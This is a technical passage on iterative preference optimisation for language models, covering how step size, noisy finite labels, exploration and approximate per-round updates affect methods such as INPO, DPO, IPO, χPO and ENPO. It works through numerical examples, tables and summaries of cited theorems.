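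Giving all methods the same η makes the comparison simple, but it doesn't show how each would do at its own best step size. EGPO also computes win rates twice per round, so part of its advantage comes from extra computation. In the cycle, its advantage at $\tau = 0.01$ is far larger than a factor of two, but at larger penalties the advantage may not make up for the extra computation.

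## How does the step size affect over-fitting to a finite set of preferences?

The convergence results so far assume that every round uses the exact win rates. Real training uses a finite set of labelled pairs, which can cause errors in the policy because the labels are noisy and the pairs leave out responses that the policy almost never writes. A smaller step size η limits the damage from noise but requires more rounds. However, no choice of η lets the policy learn about a response that it never samples.

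### What a single label does

INPO's pair loss trains the policy to raise the log-ratio of each winner to its loser by $\eta/2$ relative to the anchors, however close the preference. If a prompt has only two responses and people are evenly split between them, the exact update would add no preference signal. But fitting a single label exactly shifts the log-ratio by $\eta/2$ towards whichever response happened to win, which multiplies that response's odds by 1.6 when $\eta = 1$, by 12 when $\eta = 5$ and by 148 when $\eta = 10$.

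Other direct methods have the same weakness. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for treating labels as certain, even when annotators split about evenly on a pair.

Now suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to B. A single label moves the log-ratio by $+\eta/2$ with probability $p$ and by $-\eta/2$ otherwise. The average movement is $\eta(p - \frac{1}{2})$ and its standard deviation is $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $n$ labels, the ratio of signal to noise is

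$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The step size cancels out of the ratio, which for a 60% preference is 0.2 with one label and 2.0 with 100. At any η, the majority favours the wrong response about 15% of the time with 25 labels and about 2% of the time with 100. A small step changes the policy less, so the same misleading labels cause a smaller error in the log-odds, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable.

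In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of noise on a closely related loss, which replaces each response's win rate with the outcome of one comparison against a sampled opponent. The noise raises the expected loss by $\eta^2$ times the variance of the difference between the two outcomes. If both responses have an even chance against every opponent, the increase is $\eta^2/2$, which is 0.5 when $\eta = 1$ and 50 when $\eta = 10$. Like the constant in INPO's pair loss, this increase doesn't change the minimiser when the data are unlimited. With a finite dataset, the noise doesn't average out, so the minimiser moves.

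### Noise over several rounds

We can follow the noise through a whole run in the two-response case. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the reference policy is uniform, and $\tau = 0.1$. Let $x_t$ be the log-odds of A over B under $\pi_t$. Against any mixture of A and B, A's win rate is higher than B's by $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The exact update is therefore $x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)x_t + 0.1\eta$, which settles at $x^* = 0.1/\tau = 1.0$, so the Nash policy gives A a probability of 73%.

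Suppose that each round provides $n$ informative labels, meaning labels on pairs with one A and one B. (A pair of identical responses has $h_t = 0$ under every policy, so it teaches nothing.) If a fraction $\hat{p}_t$ of the labels favour A, the pair loss is smallest at $h_t = \eta(\hat{p}_t - \frac{1}{2})$, and the log-odds follow

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,x_t + \eta\big(\hat{p}_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

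The labels in different rounds are independent. Starting from $x = 0$, the mean squared error after $T$ rounds is

$$(1-\eta\tau)^{2T}(x^*)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\tau)^{2k}$$

The left-hand term is the policy's remaining distance from its target, and the sum is the accumulated noise. With three rounds of 100 labels and $\eta = 1$, the policy covers only 27% of the distance, and the remaining 0.73 is nearly the whole error. With $\eta = 10$, the greedy update, the policy covers the full distance in one round, but noise alone gives an error of $10 \times \sqrt{0.24/100} \approx 0.49$, which would typically put A's probability anywhere between 62% and 82%. With $\eta = 5$, the remaining distance is 0.125 and the noise is 0.28, for a combined error of 0.31.

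The table lists the root-mean-square error in the log-odds for several schedules. A policy that never trained would have an error of 1.0.

| Rounds | Labels per round | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 | Best constant η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 3.3 (error 0.51) |
| 3 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.8 (error 0.31) |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.6 (error 0.12) |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 2.3 (error 0.19) |

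With 25 labels per round, the greedy update performs barely better than no training. Larger steps work better when there are more labels per round or fewer rounds.

Small steps do better over many rounds because they average the labels. Each round multiplies the weight of all earlier labels by $1 - \eta\tau$. The greedy update sets this factor to zero, so only the last 100 labels affect the result. At $\eta = 1$ the factor is 0.9, and dozens of rounds contribute. In a long run, the noise is as small as if the greedy update had $(2-\eta\tau)/(\eta\tau)$ times as many labels. This multiplier is 19 at $\eta = 1$ and three at $\eta = 5$. However, smaller steps take longer to get within 10% of the target, with 22 rounds needed at $\eta = 1$ and four at $\eta = 5$.

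A decaying step gets some of both. The schedule from the last-iterate theorems, $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, gives step sizes of 6.7, 5 and 4 for the three rounds. With 100 labels per round, the final error is 0.28, slightly better than with any constant step. A single greedy round with all 300 labels does equally well, because with only two responses, A's advantage over B is the same against every opponent and sampling again gains nothing. With more responses, the win rates depend on the opponent, and a greedy round may start the oscillation described earlier.

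The best step size η depends on the strength of the preference. With three rounds of 100 labels, the best constant step is about 7.4 for a 90% preference but zero for an exact tie, where the policy is already correct and any step only adds noise. A dataset with many near-ties therefore needs a smaller step than one where the judge has clear favourites, and filtering out near-ties has a similar effect to collecting more labels.

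These calculations treat each prompt separately and assume that the network fits its labels exactly. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so labels on similar prompts partly average out, and having only one label per pair is less of a problem than the calculations suggest. How much the labels average out has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues left the finite-sample analysis of INPO to future work. Their step size, 200 after conversion, can work only because the network doesn't fit the labels exactly, either because it shares weights across prompts or because training stops early.

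### Why DPO has no limit of its own

INPO's target is at least finite. To explain why DPO's isn't, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put several methods into one family. Each method maximises the average of some increasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, less the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

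Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the comparison responses. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and ordinary reward maximisation both correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This function is steepest near 0% and 100%, so raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to it, while raising one from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% it is infinite, so no finite penalty can limit how far the policy moves.

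When a pair has only a few labels, they often all agree even if people in general disagree about the pair. Suppose the reference is uniform and $\tau = 1$. If a pair has four labels that split three to one, DPO fits odds of 3 to 1. If all four labels agree, or the pair has only one label, DPO pushes the odds towards infinity.

In an actual run, the gap between the two responses in a pair stays finite. The gradient on the pair shrinks as the gap widens, so the gap grows ever more slowly, and its final size depends on when training stops. In iterative DPO with a moving reference, the coefficient β plays the role of $1/\eta$ when the labels reveal the true preferences, but on pairs with a single label it does not limit how far one round can move the policy. That limit depends on the length of the round and the optimiser learning rate.

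Stopping early is thus a form of regularisation, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note. Choosing when to stop is harder. Barla and colleagues point out that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses.

Training a separate reward model happens to limit this over-fitting. Infinite rewards would also fit unanimous labels best here, but developers regularise the reward model, so it under-fits those labels and outputs moderate rewards. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

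### What a bounded target fixes

IPO, their remedy, uses the preference probability directly, $\Psi(q) = q$. Going from 98% to 99% now counts no more than any other one-point gain, and the function never exceeds 1. In the four-label example, with the comparison responses split evenly between A and B, a three-to-one vote gives odds of 1.28 to 1 and a unanimous vote gives 1.65 to 1. A larger τ strengthens the penalty and brings both odds closer to even. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues on a small bandit problem (repeated choice among a few fixed options), in which DPO was prone to over-fitting and IPO avoided it.

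The bound limits the damage a mistaken label can do, but the label still has a target as large as a correct one's, in the opposite direction. The bound is also loose when $\tau$ is small. IPO's target for one label is $1/(2\tau)$, which is 0.5 nats when $\tau = 1$ but 50 nats when $\tau = 0.01$, and odds of $e^{50}$ are effectively infinite. In IPO, $\tau$ sets both this target and the strength of the reference penalty. INPO separates the two, so its one-label target of $\eta/2$ can be small even when the reference penalty is weak. This is the main advantage of several moderate rounds over one greedy round when the labels are noisy.

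*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like other pairwise losses, doesn't keep each response's own probability near the reference. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C a third each, the data contain only the pair of A and B, and the target odds of A to B are 1.65 to 1. A policy that gives A 1.65%, B 1% and C the remaining 97% has a loss of zero, even though the data contain no evidence in favour of C. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.96 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

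### Over-optimisation and the χ² penalty

Barla and colleagues call a run over-optimised when the training loss keeps improving while the model's responses stop improving or get worse, sometimes becoming worse than the starting model's. Their theoretical explanation is based on coverage, measured by a concentrability coefficient, which is how much more often a policy writes some response than the dataset contains it. For DPO, the known guarantees depend on the worst coefficient over all policies, so one badly covered policy that looks good by luck can spoil the result, even when the data cover an excellent policy thoroughly. If a method is suitably pessimistic about responses missing from the data, its guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy it is compared with, so its result is competitive with any policy that the data cover well.

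One way to build in pessimism is to change the penalty. The method χPO, by Huang and colleagues, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)} - 1$$

The case for this particular measure comes from a short inequality. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of response $y$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that wrote the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

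$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}|e(y)| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[e(y)^2]}$$

Training can make the error on the data small, and the χ² divergence then limits how much larger the error can be on the new policy's responses. KL divergence is much less sensitive to this risk. For example, if a policy raises the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats, which looks moderate. The χ² divergence is about 249, so a typical error of 0.01 on the data could become 0.16 for the new policy.

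Adding half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty changes the exact solution from an exponential to something close to a straight line. The condition for the best policy becomes

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\tau} - c$$

where $c$ is the same for every response. If the right-hand side is 10, the policy makes the response about 8 times as likely as the reference does. With the KL penalty alone, the same value would make it 22,000 times as likely. At the other end the logarithm still dominates, so a unanimous vote can still push a losing response towards zero unless something else caps the gap. The χ² term protects against promoting responses on thin evidence, which is a different failure from the one that IPO addresses.

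According to Barla and colleagues, the guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Offline datasets often break this assumption. For example, the popular UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Training in rounds fits the assumption better, because $\pi_t$ generates the pairs and its probabilities are available. Keeping only the best and worst of several samples weakens this advantage, since the selected pairs no longer follow the distribution of $\pi_t$.

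For data of unknown origin, Barla and colleagues propose Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which splits the dataset into disjoint parts and trains a lightweight DPO-style policy on each. PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any member of the ensemble assigns, after a correction for scale, and renormalises. A response that has a high probability under one member because of a few lucky labels does not keep it, because the other members were not trained on those labels. To generate a response, PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a candidate from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, so prompts on which the members disagree take longer to answer.

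The guarantee for PEPO covers only the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and responses and no generalisation between them. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. These gains are consistent with DPO learning quirks of its sample, but they don't show that this is the cause, because combining several models often helps for other reasons.

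### When a response drops out of the data

The step size determines how much a noisy label reduces coverage in the next round. In the two-response example with a uniform reference, half of all sampled pairs contain both A and B, and only these pairs are informative. If a single label in the first round wrongly favours B, an exact fit with $\eta = 1$ leaves 47% of the next round's pairs informative. The share falls to 14% with $\eta = 5$ and to about 1.3% with $\eta = 10$.

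The reference penalty may not bring A back. In the exact update, the pull towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts on every response, but in the pair loss it acts only through the pairs in the data. If no pair contains A, the loss has no term that would restore it.

Responses that are rare from the start have the same problem. In *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability*, Vansover-Hager, Schliserman and colleagues (2026) prove that under exact mirror descent with KL as the distance, a difference of ε between two starting policies can grow by a factor of about $e^{\eta T}$ over $T$ rounds, even when the losses are linear. Suppose A always beats B, there is no reference penalty, and training runs for three rounds at $\eta = 10$. The odds of A grow by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. If the starting model gives A a probability of one in a million, A ends up with 77%, but if it gives A one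 in a billion, A ends up with 0.3%. A penalty towards an anchor reduces this sensitivity, but Vansover-Hager and colleagues find that an anchor at the starting policy, the usual choice in preference optimisation, helps less than one chosen independently of it.

The exact update at least promotes A in both cases, but training on samples probably won't. If the policy generates 10,000 pairs and A has a probability of one in a million, the chance that A appears even once is 2%.

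### INPO can need exponentially many samples

Nan and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound for INPO. Their example has three responses. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are even. The reference policy almost always answers B and gives A and C a tiny probability each:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(C) = e^{-1/(4\tau)}$$

In the first round, the policy is very likely to write nothing but B. Every pair then consists of two copies of B, the loss is the same for every policy, and leaving the policy unchanged is a valid way to minimise it. The next round starts from the same place. With $n$ pairs in each of $T+1$ rounds, Nan and colleagues prove that if

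$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the duality gap never falls below a fixed positive value, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$.

For $\tau = 0.02$, the reference policy writes A about four times in a million, while the Nash policy would write it about 79% of the time. The chance that the policy has learned nothing is still at least 50% after 33,500 pairs, or after 9 billion pairs for $\tau = 0.01$. A policy that has learned nothing has a duality gap of about 0.5, measured against all possible challengers.

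The step size doesn't appear in the condition, because when the loss is constant, multiplying its target by a larger $\eta$ changes nothing. The problem in this example comes entirely from the sampling. With exact win rates, $\tau = 0.02$ and $\eta = 5$, mirror descent would make A as likely as B in about seven rounds.

The example is hard because A is rare, and the time to find a response is roughly the inverse of its probability whatever τ is. The penalty determines how rare a response can be and still matter. No response can gain more than $1/\tau$ nats relative to another at the Nash policy, so with a strong penalty a very rare response stays rare and missing it makes little difference. With a weak penalty, the best policy may consist mostly of responses that the starting model hardly ever writes. In the published INPO settings τ is about 0.0017, and the bound would allow for a response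 with a probability of $e^{-150}$. A good starting model may well write good answers far more often than that, in which case the worst case is a poor guide to its training. The bound rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often real prompts resemble the example.

### Deliberate exploration

The remedy that Nan and colleagues propose, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy whose only purpose is to find useful comparisons. Each round has three steps:

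1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and add them to all the pairs collected so far. Estimate the win rate of every response in this dataset by comparing it with fresh samples from the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent target on the whole dataset, with an extra term that rewards a high probability for the current policy's own recent responses. This term keeps the new policy close to the last one.
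3. Choose a new explorer. It should write responses on which the new policy disagrees most with some alternative policy, relative to how much the two already disagree on the existing pairs.

An explorer chosen this way generates responses on which the data are still inconclusive. In the three-response example, we can't use the pairs of identical B's to distinguish a policy that favours A from one that doesn't, so the search favours an explorer that generates A.

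The regret bound for ENPO avoids the exponential factor and grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}/\tau^2$, apart from logarithms and a coefficient for the complexity of the set of policies. The theorem uses a very conservative step size, $\eta = 2\tau/(1+4\tau^2)$. For $\tau = 0.02$, this gives $\eta = 0.04$, and the policy would need on the order of 1,250 rounds to replace most of its old evidence. The guarantee applies to the best policy of the run or to a mixture of all the run's policies.

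The theoretical version also needs a lot of data and computation. Round $t$ takes on the order of $t^3$ comparisons, or about a million in round 100, and finding the explorer requires a search over all policies. A variant called BENPO reduces the regret to order $\log T / \tau$, but it must fit an explicit preference model and solve a game exactly in every round. For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the demanding steps with approximations that are easier to compute.

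### Why greedy sampling seems to need no exploration

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that appears to contradict all this. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, they show that the regret of a learner with no exploration bonus grows only as $\log T$, even when preferences contain cycles. Earlier work on the same setting had reached $\sqrt{T}$, and needed deliberate optimism about uncertain responses to do so.

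"Greedy" here means that the learner uses its estimates as they are, which is a different sense from the greedy update with $\eta\tau = 1$. In each round, the learner compares one response from its current policy with one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far, and computes the exact Nash policy for that model, which it uses in the next round. Because it solves the estimated game exactly, there is no mirror descent step and hence no step size, and oscillation can't occur. (The parameter called η in the paper is $1/\tau$.)

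The proof relies on a fact that also holds for the exact mirror descent update: every candidate for the Nash policy stays within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of the reference. Whatever the best policy writes, the reference policy writes too, at worst $e^{1/\tau}$ times less often. Comparisons with samples from the reference therefore eventually cover everything that matters. The full bound is of order

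$$e^{1/\tau}\, d\,\log\!\left(\frac{N T}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate preference models and $d$ measures how complex they are. The factor $e^{1/\tau}$ is 2.7 when $\tau = 1$, about 22,000 when $\tau = 0.1$, and 485 million when $\tau = 0.05$. Regret can't exceed order $T$ in any case. With $\tau = 0.05$, and leaving out all the other factors, the bound only starts to improve on that trivial limit after about 10 billion rounds.

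The two results are therefore compatible. Nan and colleagues show that INPO can stay stuck for about $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples, and the greedy bound is vacuous over that many samples. Their three-response example also shows how regret can grow logarithmically in $T$ and still have an exponentially large constant. Suppose the greedy learner has two candidate models, the true one and one in which B beats everything. As long as it samples only B, both fit the data equally well. If it picks the wrong one, it keeps answering B and incurs a fixed regret every round until it samples A. A single comparison of A with B then identifies the true model, and the regret almost stops growing. Regret therefore grows slowly for very large $T$, but the regret from the wait remains in the constant. Wu, Yang and colleagues list whether this factor is necessary as an open question; the example suggests that some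 exponential factor is unavoidable when ties between models are broken unluckily.

Their assumptions also make the learner's task easier than INPO's. The true preference model must be among the candidates, so a comparison on one prompt can inform the others. The learner must also be able to compute a Nash policy exactly. Neither condition holds for a language model trained directly on pairs.

| Method | Responses it compares | Regret over T rounds | Dependence on τ |
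|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | both from the current policy | can be of order T at first | stuck for about e^(1/(4τ)) samples in the worst case |
| Greedy sampling | one from the current policy, one from π_ref | order log T | factor of e^(1/τ) |
| ENPO | one from an earlier policy, one from an explorer | order √T | polynomial in 1/τ |
| BENPO | chosen by a search over responses | order log T | factor of 1/τ |

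In simulations by Wu, Yang and colleagues, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with deliberate optimism. The test problems had six possible responses and $\tau = 1$, where the exponential factor is only 2.7. The results confirm that exploration adds little when the penalty is strong, but they don't cover the weak penalties that developers use with INPO. The companion theorem for a fixed dataset has even larger constants, with a factor of $e^{8/\tau}$ in the number of comparisons it requires.

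Greedy methods may still do better in practice than these bounds suggest, partly because regret is a demanding measure. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes learning which response is best from learning the right probability for every response. If only the top-ranked response counts, the greedy learner's total regret stays bounded however long it runs. The proof assumes that a reward describes the preferences and that the best response leads all others by a fixed margin. Similarly, in the two-response example, a majority vote over 100 labels identifies the better response about 98% of the time at any step size, but the error in the policy's log-odds still depends heavily on η.

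## What happens when a round's update is only approximate?

The convergence results for mirror descent assume that every round ends exactly at the policy the update rule specifies. In practice, a developer trains the network on the round's pairs for a limited number of gradient steps, so the network usually doesn't reach that policy. Zhou and colleagues object to methods like INPO because they solve each round's optimisation problem only approximately, and the errors accumulate from round to round.

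### Step size, learning rate and the length of a round

Three settings determine how far the policy moves in a round. The step size η sets the target, the optimiser learning rate α sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, and the number of gradient steps K sets how long the network trains. K grows with the number of epochs (passes over the round's pairs).

Take the first round of INPO, with a single pair of equally likely responses and a label that prefers A to B. The loss is $(h - \eta/2)^2$, and $h$ starts at zero. Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number, or logit, per response, so that $h$ depends only on the difference between two logits. Each plain gradient step then covers a fraction $4\alpha$ of the remaining distance, and after K steps

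$$h_K = f\,\frac{\eta}{2}, \qquad f = 1 - (1-4\alpha)^K$$

In later rounds, the same fraction $f$ scales the pull towards the reference. If $x_t$ is the log-ratio of A to B under $\pi_t$ and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-ratio under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training ends at

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - f\eta\tau)\,x_t + f\eta\tau\,x_{\text{ref}} + f\,\frac{\eta}{2}$$

A round that covers only a fraction $f$ of the distance to the full update has exactly the same effect as a full update with step size $f\eta$ and the same τ. If a round covers 1% of the distance, the published INPO step size of 200 acts like a step size of 2, and the reference's share falls from 1/3 to 1/300.

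Stopping a round early can therefore make an unstable η stable, although the round may have to stop very early. In the three-way cycle where each response beats the next 90% of the time, the stability limit at INPO's τ of about 0.0017 is $\eta \approx 0.06$. To stay below that limit, a round would have to cover less than about 0.03% of the distance.

The effect of η also depends on the optimiser. Language models rarely train with plain gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues use AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. At the start of a round, for a fixed τ, η affects only the length of the gradient, and AdamW largely cancels that effect. The learning rate then sets how fast the policy moves, and η makes a difference only once the policy gets close to its target.

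The table shows $h$ for the single pair under both kinds of step. Each plain step covers 1% of the remaining distance to the target. The AdamW columns are for an idealised optimiser that moves $h$ by 0.02 per step and stops at the target.

| Gradient steps | Plain, η = 2 | Plain, η = 20 | Plain, η = 200 | AdamW, η = 2 | AdamW, η = 20 | AdamW, η = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
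| 100 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 63 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

Training with η = 20 and η = 200 gives the same result after 100 AdamW steps. A developer who varies η only in short rounds may therefore wrongly conclude that training is insensitive to the step size. In longer rounds η does have an effect, but the model also fits the noise in the labels more closely.

### How accurate does a round have to be?

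A single fraction $f$ describes one pair, but with many responses the shortfall differs between them. Schlisselberg and colleagues study this general problem and define a step as ε-approximate if its value of the mirror descent objective (the version multiplied by η) is within ε of the minimum. When KL is the distance and every policy is allowed, this condition means that the KL divergence from the new policy to the exact update, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}^{\text{exact}})$, is at most ε.

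This measure is barely sensitive to errors on rare responses. Suppose a response has probability $p$ and the exact update would raise its log-odds by η. If the policy doesn't change, the error is only about $p\,(e^\eta - 1 - \eta)$ nats, which shrinks with $p$. A policy can therefore meet a strict-looking tolerance in every round and still never raise the probability of a rare response that has become the best one.

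Their lower bound uses this effect with two options. The first option loses for a long stretch, then wins for the rest of the run. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 losing rounds, its probability falls from one half to about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. The exact update would bring it back to one half after 100 winning rounds. But a policy that doesn't change at all makes an error of $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ nats per round, so any looser tolerance allows the probability to stay at 0.000045. If the run has 200 winning rounds, the final regret is about 8 with the exact update and about 107 with the unchanged policy.

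Longer runs make the problem exponentially worse. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that if

$$\varepsilon \ge 4\eta\, e^{-\eta T/3}$$

then there are losses and ε-approximate steps for which the regret grows in proportion to $T$. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is about $10^{-16}$, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. A companion theorem shows that the exponential form is right, because the usual regret bound survives if ε is below roughly $e^{-\eta T/2}$ times a polynomial factor.

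The exponent contains the product $\eta T$, so larger steps make this kind of failure more likely by driving losing responses to smaller probabilities. Small steps also need accurate updates, because a policy that doesn't move at all is already close to the exact update. If two responses are equally likely and their win rates differ by 0.1, the error from not moving is about $0.00125\,\eta^2$ nats. Making the step ten times smaller makes this error a hundred times smaller, so a policy that doesn't move may meet a fixed tolerance at $\eta = 0.1$ even if it would fail the same tolerance at $\eta = 1$.

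### When polynomial accuracy is enough

The exponential requirement comes from combining KL with losses that can reverse after a long time. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that changing either the KL or the losses can remove the requirement.

Other distances stop probabilities from collapsing so quickly. The rate of collapse depends on how sharply the distance's generating function curves near zero. For negative entropy, the curvature grows like $1/p$ as a probability $p$ shrinks. For the log-barrier, $-\sum_y \log \pi(y)$, it grows like $1/p^2$, and the Tsallis entropies considered here lie in between. In a simplified one-dimensional case that starts at 1, a total push of $\eta T = 10$ lowers the value to $e^{-10}$ with negative entropy but only to $1/11$ with the log-barrier. The log-barrier then tolerates errors of order $\eta^2/(T^2 d^2)$ for $d$ options, a bound that is polynomial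 in the run length $T$.

The log barrier would be a poor substitute for KL in a language model. Its tolerance for error in the update shrinks with the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large. Its update also adds a term of order η to $1/\pi(y)$, whereas KL's adds one to $\log \pi(y)$. If a response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, adding 1 to its inverse, $10^{100}$, barely changes it, so the property that stops probabilities from collapsing would also keep most of them almost fixed.

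Random losses can make larger errors tolerable without a change of distance. If the losses in each round are independent draws from one distribution, the policy starts uniform, and $\eta = \sqrt{\log d / T}$, then an error of at most $\delta/(6d^2T^4)$ preserves the usual regret bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. The best option's cumulative loss rarely exceeds another option's by more than about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this step size then keeps its probability from becoming exponentially small. However, the result requires that the learner can choose any distribution over the options. For some restricted sets of distributions, the regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the errors are exponentially small.

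A fixed reward is another favourable case, because good responses stay good. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse mirror descent on rewards with a limited inner loop, and their measure of a round's error is the same KL divergence. They prove that the last policy keeps the convergence rate of exact mirror descent if every round's error is at most

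$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2 \log(eT)}$$

where $C$ is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. With $C = 10$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, a step size of 1 requires 30 rounds with errors below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. A step size of 0.1 requires 300 rounds with errors below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

Smaller steps require more accuracy, but they also make that accuracy easier to reach. For policies that are linear in fixed features, Huang and colleagues show that the round's target gives any response at most $e^{4\eta B}$ times the probability that the partly trained policy gives it, where $B$ is a limit on the size of the rewards. When this ratio is large, the gradient can almost vanish while the policy is still far from its target. The bound is about 55 for $\eta = 1/B$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ for $\eta = 10/B$.

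### Do errors carry over between rounds?

Each round of mirror descent starts from the policy that the last round actually produced, so errors carry over from one round to the next. Schlisselberg and colleagues compare this with follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), which fits each new policy to the sum of all past losses, starting from a fixed anchor. With exact steps, KL as the distance and a constant η, the two algorithms produce the same policies. With approximate steps, an error of $\varepsilon$ in each round adds at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ per round to FTRL's regret. The error of $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ that left mirror descent stuck would add at most about 0.2 to FTRL's regret over the same 300 rounds.

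An FTRL version of preference training would fit $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to a running total of win rates against every earlier policy. The judge would have to compare each new response with samples from all those policies, so the number of comparisons per response would grow with every round.

The reference penalty provides some of the same protection. If we ignore an error's effect on later win rates, the penalty multiplies an old error in a log-ratio by $1-\eta\tau$ each round, just as it discounts old labels. Errors of size $\delta$ in every round then add up to at most $\delta/(\eta\tau)$, whereas without the penalty their total has no limit. The bound is $3\delta$ when $\eta\tau = 1/3$ and $100\delta$ when $\eta\tau = 0.01$.

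Schlisselberg and colleagues' analysis does not include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so applying their lower bound to preference training is an inference. Under exact updates, a penalty with weight $\tau$ keeps every response's probability above $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its reference value, however long training runs. This suggests that the required accuracy should stop tightening after about $1/(\eta\tau)$ rounds, but nobody has proved this for approximate updates. The minimum gives little protection when $\tau$ is small, because the factor is $e^{-10}$ for $\tau = 0.1$ and $e^{-600}$ for the published INPO settings.

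The losses also differ because, in the preference game, they come from changes in the policy itself. If one response beats all the others, it has the highest win rate in every round, and the game resembles one with a fixed reward. In a cycle, a response can lose for many rounds and then become the best reply, as in the lower bound. Approximation errors are therefore likely to do the most harm in games where exact mirror descent already oscillates.

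The lower bound also shows only that some sequence of small errors is harmful. The errors in real training could be more benign, but gradient descent on sampled pairs is biased toward the harmful kind. Responses that $\pi_t$ rarely generates get little weight in the gradient, so a short round leaves them furthest from their targets.

### One gradient step as a complete update

Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner loop by designing a loss for which a single gradient step is a complete mirror descent update. The loss is a version of online IPO:

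$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \text{uniform}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The pairs come from a uniform distribution over all responses, and the win rates are still measured against the current policy. For a table policy with logits $\theta(y)$, the gradient at $\pi_t$ is

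$$\frac{4}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\left[\theta_t(y) - \theta_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\tau}\right]$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response. With a learning rate of $\alpha = \eta\tau|\mathcal{Y}|/4$, one step gives

$$\theta_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t(y) + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) + \text{constant}$$

This is the logarithm of the mirror descent update. The learning rate and the step size become a single setting, and there is no inner minimisation to stop early.

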